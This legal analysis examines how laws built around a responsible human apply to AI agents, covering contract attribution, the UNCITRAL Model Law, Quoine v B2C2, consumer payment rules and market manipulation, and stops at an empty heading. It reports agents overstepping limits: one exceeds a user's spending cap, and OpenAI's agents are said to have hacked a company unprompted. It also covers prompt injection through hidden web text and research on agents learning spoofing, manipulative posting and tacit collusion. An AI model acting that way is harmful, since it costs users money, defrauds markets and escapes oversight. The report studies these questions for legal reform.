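# Laws that assume a responsible human operator, and what AI agents do to them

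## The human roles that laws take for granted

Most legal rules assume that a human is involved. Contract law assumes that someone agrees, criminal law that someone intends, and the rules for hospitals, roads and ships that someone judges, steers and answers for the result. Lawmakers seldom spelled this out, because only humans could do these things. That has changed with AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. When an agent takes over a person's task, a rule written with the person in mind may still work or may fail, depending on what the rule relied on the person to do.

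In September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote in its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* that federal rules "often rest on assumptions about human-operated systems". The assumptions it listed include that the reasons for a decision trace back to a human actor, and that a human supervises the work or can step in.

By the end of 2026, AI agents had become ordinary consumer products. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, keeps working after the user leaves, and asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can both access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots can also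 send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, December 2026). The US brokerage Robinhood has begun offering trading agents to millions of customers, who choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). In several US cities, Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver.

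### Three ways to require a human

The most direct way for a law to require a human is to name one, by reserving a task for a "natural person", which means a human being, or putting a duty on "the driver". The word "person" alone is broader, because companies are legal persons, which can hold rights, owe duties, sue and be sued in their own name. Both the UK's Interpretation Act 1978 and the US Dictionary Act define "person" to include companies unless the context indicates otherwise. A rule about "any person" therefore usually covers companies, but it excludes software, which is neither a human being nor a legal person. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, concludes in *AI and the Law* (2025) that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant or prosecutor has to find a human or a company to hold accountable for it.

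A rule can also require a human without mentioning one, by demanding something that only humans were thought to have, such as intent, a signature or professional judgement. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that negligence law measures conduct against a "reasonable person" and that most crimes require *mens rea*, a "guilty mind". Such requirements are easy to miss when searching the statute book. Unlike a requirement for a "natural person", they are also open to argument, because someone can always claim that the software has what the rule demands, or something close enough. Kolt cites proposals for a "reasonable robot" standard and for definitions of intent that would fit an algorithm.

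Finally, laws can assume a human operator through their sanctions. A rule that doesn't specify who performs a task may still depend on the threat of prison, or of losing a licence, to make whoever performs it careful. Kolt reviews the substitutes that scholars have suggested for AI agents, such as disabling them, deregistering them or confiscating their assets, and finds problems with each. Developers have little reason to build in a punishment that would lose them business. In future, humans may be unable to switch off agents more capable than they are. Nobody knows whether any of these threats would deter even today's AI agents, whose motivations may be nothing like a person's or a company's.

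### Acts, consequences and two kinds of agent

When software does harm, people tend to confuse two legal questions. Attribution determines whose act a machine's output counts as. Liability is the legal consequence, such as damages or a penalty, that may follow once the act is attributed to someone. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise businesses. It told owners that they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, so a court would first have to decide whether it counts as the city's own statement (attribution), and then whether the city owes anything to a café owner who acted on it and lost a claim for wages (liability).

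Sometimes no one is liable for an injury even when it is clear whose machine caused it. The Law Commission imagines a domestic robot, tested to every applicable standard, that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons no one can establish. Under the English law of negligence, a court could well find the injury foreseeable, because even a very small risk can count as foreseeable. But a maker that took all reasonable precautions has not breached its duty of care, so the family may recover nothing from it in negligence.

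Strict liability, which does not depend on proof of fault or intent, is one answer to such cases, though it still requires a defendant. European countries, including the UK, have applied a version of it to producers of defective products since the 1980s. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call whether lawmakers should impose it on those who deploy AI agents "a live legal question". They warn that it would discourage people from using agents at all unless deployers also had some way to manage and insure the exposure.

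This report also distinguishes the operator from the duty-holder. The operator is the person a law assumes is running the activity as it happens, such as a driver, a trader or a ship's master. The duty-holder is the person or company on whom a rule places an obligation, whether or not they are present at the act. A haulage firm that must keep its lorries roadworthy is a duty-holder, even though its drivers operate them.

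The word "agent" needs the most care, because lawyers used it long before programmers did. In US law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control, and who can bind the principal in dealings with others. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) finds that this definition only partly overlaps with the one in computer science. A human agent has agreed to the job, owes the principal loyalty and pays for mistakes. Someone authorized to spend $100 on a courier who spends $150 may owe the principal the other $50. The paper also mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. Its user cannot collect the difference from the bot. Whether an AI agent could nonetheless count as an agent in law is a separate dispute.

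### Five roles

Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, argue that once an organisation removes the human from the critical step, it becomes unclear who exercised judgment, who had authority and who is accountable. These are separate gaps, and a law may have one without the others. They were hard to tell apart while one person filled every role. Somebody who hires a van for the day fills five roles: they sign the rental terms, hold a driving licence, steer, know or don't know that a brake light is out, and pay the fine if the police pull the van over.

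The *source of agreement* is the person whose consent makes something binding on them or permissible towards them, such as the hirer who accepts the charges or the patient who accepts an operation. The *bearer of a state of mind* is the person whose knowledge, intention or recklessness turns an act into a wrong. To convict someone of perjury in England, for example, prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew or believed that the statement was false. US lawyers use the term *scienter* for the guilty state of mind that some offences and claims require. In contract cases, courts mostly judge agreement by outward signs such as a signature, but prosecutors must prove the guilty state of mind itself, and a defendant who lacked it may go free whatever the outward signs suggested.

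The *holder of a qualification* is a person whom a state or a profession has examined and admitted to an activity, and can later expel. The person keeps this status even when not doing the activity, so a licensed driver asleep in the back seat is still licensed but has no control of the car. The *controller at the moment of action* is whoever can steer, stop or change what is happening while it is happening. A passenger who grabs the wheel becomes the controller, even without a licence.

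The last role is the *person who must answer*, meaning whoever a court or regulator can order afterwards to explain, pay or accept punishment. This person need not have been present. If the van's brakes fail because the hire company neglected them, the company can owe damages even though none of its staff was on board. A technical record of what an agent did does not by itself identify this person. Blycha and colleagues observe that current protocols for AI agents can establish that an agent exists and that somebody gave it technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. They call this the "legal attribution gap".

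### The replacement test

We can test any rule by supposing that software replaces the person and performs the task at least as well, then asking which of these roles is left unfilled. Assuming good performance separates the legal problem from the engineering one. A role counts as unfilled only if the rule needed it and neither the software nor anyone else still fills it.

Suppose a safety rule for building sites requires "a competent person" to watch for fire during welding. A builder replaces that person with heat cameras and an AI agent that can sound the alarm, cut power to the welding equipment and call the fire brigade.

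| Role | What the rule needs | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of agreement | Nothing; the duty applies whether or not the lookout likes it | Not in play |
| Bearer of a state of mind | Attention, but no intent or guilty knowledge | Cameras that reliably detect heat arguably do the watching |
| Holder of a qualification | "Competent", so training or experience that an inspector can check | Empty, until somebody sets a standard of competence for software |
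| Controller at the moment of action | Someone able to raise the alarm and stop the work | Filled as far as the equipment reaches; nobody can lead a confused visitor outside |
| Person who must answer | Someone to discipline or prosecute if the watch fails | Depends on who owes the duty |

In the bottom row, liability depends on how the rule is drafted. If the full rule reads "the builder shall ensure that a competent person keeps a fire watch", the builder holds the duty and remains liable as before. If the duty falls on the lookout alone, removing the lookout removes the only possible defendant. The word "person" is also a problem, because even a system that passes a competence test is not a person. The builder might argue that the company supplying the system is a competent person, and a court would have to decide whether the context requires a human.

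This rule therefore fails in one or two places, and a modest amendment could fix it by setting a competence standard and specifying who owes the duty. That would not require a theory of machine minds. But if a further clause made it an offence to leave the watch "knowingly", state of mind would start to matter. If the cameras fail at night and no human receives the alert, there may be nobody who knew that the watch had lapsed.

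The difficulty of such a repair depends partly on where the requirement appears in the law. The Office of Science and Technology Policy distinguishes a "regulatory mismatch" from a "structural incompatibility". An example of the first is a mandatory supervision rule, which an agency can often waive while still meeting the rule's goal. In the second, key legal concepts assume human actors, and the fix may require new legislation.

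An empty role doesn't always need repair, either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, answered the Office's notice by rejecting the idea that existing laws are a hindrance to AI "rather than a necessary protection for those affected by it". EPIC has a point. Some laws require a human only because nothing else could do the job when they were written. In others the human is the purpose of the rule, as with the right in UK data protection law to object to certain decisions that software makes alone. The test finds the empty role in both kinds of law, but it can't show whether something other than a human should fill it, because that depends on the rule's purpose.

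### Companies have no minds either

One objection to this is that courts have dealt with companies for centuries, even though a company has no body to imprison and no mind to be guilty. Kolt raises this objection to the article's own thesis, extends it to governments, and calls the law's record with both "mixed".

English lawyers have given the objection considerable weight. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which coordinates legal statements on new technology, published one on harm from AI. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the statement concluded that English law can largely cope without a special liability regime, using established tools such as contract, negligence and product liability. In the United States, the International Center for Law & Economics's *OSTP AI Comments 2025* (2025) similarly argues that technology-neutral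 statutes already address most AI-related harms. The Law Commission is more worried about gaps in liability, but it concedes that they are not new, since humans and companies also cause plenty of harm for which no one is liable.

This argument is strong for claims over accidental harm, because some company usually built, sold or deployed the software, and a court can make that company pay. But the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's own summary of *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* limits the statement to non-deliberate harms under private law. That excludes criminal guilt and professional licensing, where the comparison with companies is much weaker.

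In a Law Commission example, a company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more agreements and starts making them, and no employee reads the messages before they go out. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 criminalises knowingly or recklessly making such statements to induce someone into certain agreements. But a company is generally guilty only if prosecutors can attribute a natural person's conduct and state of mind to it, and here no natural person knew about the false statements. Prosecutors may also fail to prove recklessness if the risk looked remote when the company deployed the system. *Operational Agency* (2026) makes the same point about US law, where corporate criminal liability still requires a culpable human whose intent the court can impute to the company.

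Qualifications and control work in much the same way. A bus company cannot take a driving test, so it hires people who have passed one to drive its buses. Although courts and lawmakers have long dealt with companies, they have therefore mostly been dealing with the people inside them.

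## Agreement in contracts formed by software

Lawyers often describe a contract as a meeting of minds. One person makes an offer, another accepts it, and both intend the deal to bind them. Taken literally, this description would rule out any contract between two computer programs. It would also cast doubt on an ordinary web purchase, since nobody at the shop knows about the order when the site confirms it.

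Courts in common law countries such as England, the United States, Australia and Singapore hold people to what their words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person in the other party's position, whatever they privately thought. This is called the objective theory of contract. In the English case of *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats that he believed were old, then refused them because they were new. The judges held that his belief alone did not release him, even if the farmer selling the oats knew about it and kept quiet. He could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that he thought the farmer was promising old oats.

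Machines fit this theory fairly well, because they can produce the outward signs of agreement. In a 1971 English case, Lord Denning held that a car park's owner makes an offer by setting out a ticket machine ready to take money, and that the driver accepts by putting money in. In 2007 the High Court in London considered software that issued insurance policies under criteria the insurers had set in advance. Each policy bound the insurer before anyone at the company knew about it. The Singapore Court of Appeal drew on both cases in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute between two companies whose programs had traded with each other overnight.

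The theory has an exception that is hard to apply to software. Someone who knows that the other side is mistaken about the terms cannot hold them to their outward signs of agreement. Contract law therefore doesn't need a mind on both sides while a deal goes as planned, but once something goes wrong, courts have to consider what people knew.

### Early rules for automated contracts

In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for US states, published the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Most states have adopted it, though New York has its own statute, as JD Supra's *New York Embraces Digital Trade Instruments* notes. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. An individual and an electronic agent can also form one, for instance when the individual clicks a button knowing that the click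 will complete a purchase. In both cases, ordinary contract law determines the terms. According to the official comment, the intention that a contract requires comes from "the programming and use of the machine".

An electronic agent in this sense is a tool, not an agent in the legal sense. The commissioners assumed in their comments that such software works only within its preset programming, but they added that autonomous agents might appear within the Act's useful life, and they left courts free to read the definition accordingly.

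Under section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided that their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act has no test for attribution, so attribution depends on other law. Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agents.

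Article 12 of the 2005 UN Electronic Communications Convention applies the same idea to international trade. A court may not hold a contract invalid solely because no natural person reviewed each action of the automated systems or the resulting deal. The Convention does not cover consumer purchases. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had joined it by May 2025, according to a status table from UNCITRAL (2025), the UN commission on trade law.

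These rules all remove the objection that no human reviewed the contract. The Convention has no article on which party the software's output is attributed to, and none of the three deals with software that does something its user never wanted. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that the earlier UN texts are inadequate for autonomous AI systems.

### The 2024 Model Law, step by step

UNCITRAL tried to fill those gaps with the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. The Model Law is a template and binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. The official guide published with the text explains most of the drafting choices (UNCITRAL, 2025).

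Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without a natural person having to review or intervene. The system may be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, or non-deterministic, as AI models usually are. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because either might suggest that software has a will. The Model Law covers both forming and performing contracts (article 2), and courts should read it with its international origin in mind (article 3). It does not require anyone to use automation (article 4). It also protects contracts written in computer code, or with terms that follow a changing source such as a market price (article 6). Articles 2 and 9 preserve other laws on how people may build and use these systems and what they must disclose about them.

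Article 5 repeats and widens the 2005 rule. A contract, or any single action connected with it, such as an offer or the rejection of an insurance claim, cannot be denied recognition on the "sole ground" that no human reviewed it. An optional paragraph gives the same protection to contracts that software performs. The drafters made it optional because in some countries it might imply that such contracts would otherwise be invalid. The protection is narrow, because a contract can still fail for other reasons, such as illegality or the parties' agreement that a person must approve it.

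Article 7 deals with attribution, in four steps:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies between them. It may be in a framework contract or in the rules of a trading platform.
2. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide lists factors that help to identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. The user need not have known about the action.
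3. An unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution.
4. Attribution does not decide liability, which other law governs.

The second step matters because many people now use systems that a company runs for them. A shopper whose agent runs on a technology company's servers is still the person using it to shop, and any complaint the shopper has against that company is a separate matter.

Article 8 softens the result by preventing the other party from relying on an action if (a) the party that article 7 holds to the action could not reasonably have expected it, and (b) the other party knew or ought to have known that it came as a surprise. The parties can agree to exclude the article, and existing remedies such as the law of mistake stay available. Brackets in UNCITRAL's official text mark the whole article as optional. Some of those involved in the drafting thought it unnecessary,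 and even harmful if it interfered with national contract law, while others thought it would help countries with little law of their own on the subject.

Under Article 10, a party who breaks a legal rule cannot escape the consequences solely by blaming the automated system, unless the law provides otherwise. The guide extends this to breach of contract. Air Canada unsuccessfully made a similar argument about its chatbot in the Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024).

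The Model Law has no rule on state of mind. The drafters considered one because a party's intent or knowledge sometimes matters in contract law, including in questions of good faith. One suggestion was to infer the user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it. The drafters left the matter to judges because national requirements and the situations in which they arise vary so much. That choice is defensible for a text meant for every legal system, but it leaves the hardest question unresolved.

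No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL (2026) counted six enactments of its model laws in 2025, all of older texts. Mauritius amended its Electronic Transactions Act in May 2026, nearly two years after the Model Law was ready, but its amendment is narrower. Parliament of Mauritius' *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026) validates contracts that automated systems form or perform, and lets people withdraw typing errors if the system gave them no chance to correct them. It has no provision on attribution or unexpected actions, and it takes effect only on dates still to be proclaimed. Adoption of the Model Law may pick up, since the Commonwealth has a model statute to help its members adopt the newer UN texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. For now, judges have to use general contract law to answer questions about attribution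 and unexpected actions.

### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it. These are the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market liquid. Quoine placed them through a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, it changed the passwords on several critical systems and forgot to update the program, which could no longer retrieve outside prices and stopped placing orders in the market where customers traded ether for bitcoin. Nobody noticed because someone had switched off the error messages.

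Over the next six days the list of open orders shrank. Two customers, the firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, were trading with borrowed ether. On 19 April the exchange's software wrongly flagged them as no longer able to repay because the market was thin, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

By then the best price came from B2C2, a trading company whose director, Maxime Boonen, had written its software almost alone. The program set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that the list might be empty and the program might stall, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. Thirteen trades went through at 10 bitcoin or slightly less, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the 12 or so it would have received at the market rate. The exchange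 had sold around 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned about 13.5.

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described filled orders as irreversible. Quoine had also posted a warning that it might cancel trades at "aberrant" values, but the court held that it had not given users enough notice for the warning to become part of the contract. Quoine's main defence was therefore that the trades were invalid because of a mistake.

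Singapore law has two versions of that defence. At common law, the contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other party merely ought to have known of the mistake, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

All five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected the common law version, and four also rejected the version in equity. The majority saw no mistake about a term, because both programs had worked exactly as programmed. The two customers had instead been wrong about whether the exchange would work properly. The majority then considered whose knowledge would matter if this did count as a mistake. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. But a deterministic program does only what its programmer has set it to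 do, so the court could infer the programmer's state of mind from the program's output.

The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether the programmer was acting to exploit that. The relevant period runs from the programming until the contract is formed, so the test also covers a programmer who learns of a mistake during that time and lets the program keep running. Boonen passed this test because the trial judge had found that he chose the fallback price mainly to protect B2C2 and keep the program working, and had not seriously considered when a trade at that price might happen. His email did not count because the contracts already existed when he sent it.

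Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term but would have set the trades aside in equity. In his view, the majority's test required almost prophetic foresight, because Boonen would have had to know in advance that any trade at his fallback price could only be an error. Lord Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords" and asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Such a trader would have recognised an error, as Boonen himself did at once.

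The majority called that kind of question artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to check the deals before they took effect. This view has some merit, since undoing trades the next morning can hurt later buyers. B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, although nobody in the case relied on those resales as a reason to let the trades stand. Lord Mance replied that a court can refuse relief when innocent buyers would suffer. That protects those buyers but leaves traders less sure which deals will last.

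### When a model writes its own offers

The majority's test works because Boonen chose the figure of 10 bitcoin, and a court could ask him why and decide whether to believe his answer.

Suppose B2C2 had instead used a language model with the instruction to quote sensible prices and keep trading, and the model had offered ether at 10 bitcoin when the market emptied. The company that trained the model would never have thought about this exchange, and the instruction from B2C2's staff would have contained no price. Nobody would have chosen the figure or been able to explain it. A court that still insisted on a programmer's knowledge would rarely find any, and whoever gained from the other side's mistake would keep the money. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two academics whom the court quoted, had warned of a similar result even for simple programs. They argued that if only knowledge at the moment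 of contract counted, using software would make a trader immune to the defence.

Parts of the test still work for AI agents. The majority required the programmer to foresee only the type of error, not the precise one, so a firm that tells its agent to look for other people's pricing mistakes would probably fail the test even if it never saw the particular deal. A firm also could not use its agent as an excuse if an employee watching the activity log recognised a mistake and let the agent carry on.

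A harder case is an agent that logs its reasoning, notes that the seller has obviously misplaced a decimal point, and then orders a hundred units. No human knew of the mistake, so on the majority's wording the sale stands. A court would probably be uncomfortable with that result. The trial judge in *Quoine* had left the point open, expecting the law to develop where a computer could "be said to have a mind of its own".

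Lord Mance's test applies easily to AI agents because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have made of the deal. A court can decide that whether a fixed rule or a model produced the price. The same is true of any rule that depends on what a party ought to have known, including limb (b) of article 8. But where a rule requires actual knowledge, the use of an AI agent leaves the court with no person whose knowledge it can examine.

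### A $500 limit and a $5,000 order

Maya, who lives in the United States, asks her AI agent to buy office chairs for her home and to spend at most $500 in total. The agent treats this as a limit per chair. It asks an online furniture shop for a quote, the shop offers ten chairs at $500 each, and the agent accepts and pays $5,000 with Maya's debit card details. Assume her state has enacted the Model Law, including the optional article 8.

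Under both article 5 and UETA, the contract isn't invalid just because nobody reviewed the order. UETA and the 2005 Convention also let people undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's automated system, but those rules don't help Maya because her own agent made the mistake.

Article 7 attributes the acceptance to the buyer, even though the agent broke her instruction, because she was using it to buy chairs and had not agreed on an attribution procedure with the shop. If she had used a human assistant, a court applying agency law would consider what authority the assistant had or appeared to have, but article 7 requires no such inquiry for software.

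Her best hope is article 8. Under limb (a), she can point out that she gave a clear limit and would never have agreed to an order for ten times that amount. The shop will answer that agents are known to misread instructions, that the agent's provider warned her about this, or that the same agent overspent last month. If a court agrees that she should have expected the error, she loses regardless of what the shop knew. Oddly, article 8 therefore protects users less as such errors become more common and better known.

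Limb (b) depends on what the shop knew or ought to have known. If it saw only an ordinary order for ten chairs, Maya is bound. But suppose the agent's request had quoted her instruction. If an employee read it and sent the $5,000 quote anyway, the shop knew. If only the shop's software processed the message, Maya can argue that a shop which receives a customer's spending limit ought to know it. If she succeeds on both limbs, the shop can't rely on the acceptance, and there is no sale, not even of one chair. The shop could have avoided this argument with a term excluding article 8, as far as consumer law allows.

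The US law of mistake leads to similar results. Under section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of case law that American courts often follow, one party's mistake about a basic assumption can make a contract voidable. The mistake must matter to the exchange, and the mistaken party must not bear the risk of it. Either enforcement must also be unconscionable, or the other party must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. Maya would have difficulty showing that she made the right kind of mistake. She had no belief about this order. She only predicted that her agent would obey her, and the *Restatement* does not treat a wrong prediction as a mistake. A court might also decide that people who use agents bear the risk of what the agents do.

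Singapore law is less favourable to her if the shop should have known but did not. She has one argument that Quoine lacked, because the majority in that case stressed that both programs had worked as intended, whereas her program did not.

The table assumes that Maya satisfies limb (a) and that a court treats her misplaced trust in the agent as a mistake whose risk she does not bear.

| What the shop knew | Article 8 | Mistake in US law | Mistake in Singapore law |
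|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Order stands | Order stands unless enforcing it would be unconscionable | Order stands |
| Its software received the $500 limit, but no employee read it | Maya probably escapes | Maya can probably cancel | Order stands unless the shop also behaved unconscionably |
| An employee read the limit and sent the quote anyway | Maya escapes | Maya can cancel | Order is void if the mistake concerned a term |
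| The shop hid text on its site telling agents to ignore limits | Maya escapes | Maya can cancel, because the shop caused the mistake | Maya can at least ask the court to set the order aside |

Maya may find it simpler to ask her bank for the money, but the federal rule that protects US consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts, Regulation E, may not help her. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A "person" is a human being or an organisation, so the agent cannot be one. If the agent was Maya's tool, Maya initiated the payment. If the company running the agent initiated it, Maya had given that company her card details, and the regulation generally excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave access. The official commentary gives the example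 of a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The ten chairs Maya received would also seem to count as a benefit.

She would have a much better claim if a thief had planted instructions on a web page and made the agent send him $5,000. The thief is a person, he had no authority to make the transfer, and she got nothing in return. The bank might still argue that she made the theft possible by giving the agent access, but she never gave the thief access. The regulation caps a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers if she reports them in time.

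Ordinarily, the shop's knowledge does not affect the bank's duty. Credit cards come under different federal rules, which also depend on authority but let a cardholder raise some disputes with the seller against the card issuer. Maya paid by debit card. If an employee did read her limit, she can demand her $5,000 back from the shop, but if the shop goes bankrupt before repaying her, Regulation E gives her no claim against the bank.

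## Intent and supervision in securities trading

Under US law on market manipulation, the same order can be lawful or criminal depending on why the trader placed it. Another set of rules requires trading firms to test, limit and monitor their systems. These rules hardly depend on anyone's state of mind, and they have worked much better for automated trading.

### Fraud and spoofing in US law

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans manipulative and deceptive devices in securities trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) implements the ban through Rule 10b-5. In *Ernst & Ernst v Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a claim under these provisions requires scienter, which it described as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough. The federal appeals courts accept recklessness but define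 it narrowly. They typically require an extreme departure from ordinary care, with a danger of misleading investors so obvious that the defendant must have known about it.

Spoofing is a narrower offence. Suppose a trader wants to buy ten futures contracts cheaply and first places a large, visible order to sell 500. Other traders read this as a sign that the price is about to fall and lower their offers. The trader buys ten at the lower price, then cancels the order for 500. The Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures, defines spoofing as making a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before execution. Honest traders routinely cancel orders as prices move, so the offence depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the Act, said in its 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough. For shares, the SEC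 pursues the same conduct under section 10(b) and similar provisions.

### The argument that nobody did it

Imagine that a trading firm gives an AI agent an account and tells it to make money. Some weeks later the agent is placing large sell orders and cancelling them as soon as its small purchases go through. Nobody at the firm suggested this. A defence lawyer could argue as follows:

1. Spoofing requires an intent to cancel.
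2. The agent is not a person, so in law it has no intent.
3. No human at the firm intended the pattern.
4. Therefore nobody committed the offence.

LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, treats it as an open question who has the required state of mind when a system places and withdraws orders on its own logic. The CFTC has often held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but it has not answered this question.

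Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, thinks the problem affects all of US securities law. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) introduces a five-part series Hall wrote for the legal news service Law360. The first article draws lessons from cryptocurrency regulation. Hall wants Congress to act promptly rather than leave the SEC to work out the rules through years of enforcement cases. In the second, Hall argues that liability depends on attributing conduct to humans and assessing "their intent and control", which becomes difficult when software plans and acts for long periods without direction. The third applies this argument to manipulation, a doctrine Hall describes as built around "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". The fourth, on disclosure, discusses whether companies can properly warn investors about systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict.

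In the last article, Hall proposes that regulators ask which system produced the outcome and who is responsible for putting it into the market, instead of asking who acted. Hall returned to the subject after OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company without human instruction. *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* considers whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

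### Manipulation that nobody programmed

The third step of the defence lawyer's argument is a factual claim, and experiments make it plausible. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) trained a trading program by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, in this case the percentage change in the value of the program's portfolio. About every 30 seconds, the program chose two numbers. One set how many shares to buy or sell, and the other set the tone, from extremely negative to extremely positive, of a social media post that a small language model wrote about the stock. About once a minute, a second trader read a sample of recent posts and traded according to their tone.

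Byrd replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one exchange-traded fund in 360 trials, and allowed the program to post in half of them. Posting raised the program's average daily profit by 50%, from about $533 to $803, and increased the second trader's losses by 14%. The program was instructed only to maximise its score and had no information about what either number meant. Some of its posts accused other traders of pumping and dumping.

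The 50% figure is less reliable than it looks. Profits varied between runs by far more than the average gain, and Byrd measured them on the same trading hours used to train the program. The second trader also could not learn to distrust the posts.

Byrd found in 2022 that a trading program that learns can also discover that spoofing is its most profitable policy when other traders watch the list of open orders. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a program of this kind that needed only a goal of making a profit and the ability to place and cancel orders at set prices to start spoofing.

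*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies an agent that could profit only by moving the price with its own trades. In the model, a trade of size *v* permanently shifts the price by θ|*v*|^δ, up for a purchase and down for a sale. With δ set at 0.1, a trade ten times as large moves the price only about 26% further. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large trades that push it down much less. Each trade also has a cost that rises with the square of its size, so this strategy is profitable only within limits.

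The agent had 21 steps and had to finish with no holdings. At moderate volatility, it found profitable strategies from limited data and beat a rival method that had the correct equations but had to estimate their parameters. At high volatility, neither method found a profitable strategy, and at low volatility the rival did better. A learning agent can evidently find this kind of loophole where a market has one. The experiment didn't test whether the agent would choose the loophole over honest trading, because it offered no honest way to make money.

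Agents can also harm a market together. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a study by Dou and colleagues in which trading agents with private information learned to trade less on it, without agreement or communication, and earned more than competition would have allowed. The study found that they held back either because rivals would punish them for trading harder or because they shared a bias in how they learned.

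Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, built a test to distinguish a real cartel from traders that only earn similar profits. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively for a single period, and compared its rival's behaviour with that in the untouched original. A member of a real cartel would retaliate. In their market, two competing traders would each order 0.71 shares per unit of private information, while two cartel members would each order 0.53 and earn an eighth more. Simple learning programs closed 86% of that gap, but their rivals never reacted and cheating was profitable. A small language model that trained against copies of itself earned about 15% more than the competitive profit in one version of the market. It also ignored its rival, and it traded exactly the same way when it had the market to itself. GPT-5.5, which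 Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, traded at the competitive level.

Cartel-like profits can therefore appear without any strategy behind them, which makes it hard to say that the agents intended anything. Intent seems easier to attribute when agents can communicate. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), an experiment with language models as sellers in a simulated market, the models colluded more when they could message one another, according to the microstructure review.

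All of this happened in simulations. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) defends simulation because it can include other traders' responses to a manipulator and market mechanics that theoretical models leave out. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. It also cites Federal Reserve experiments in which such agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did.

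### Where the argument holds

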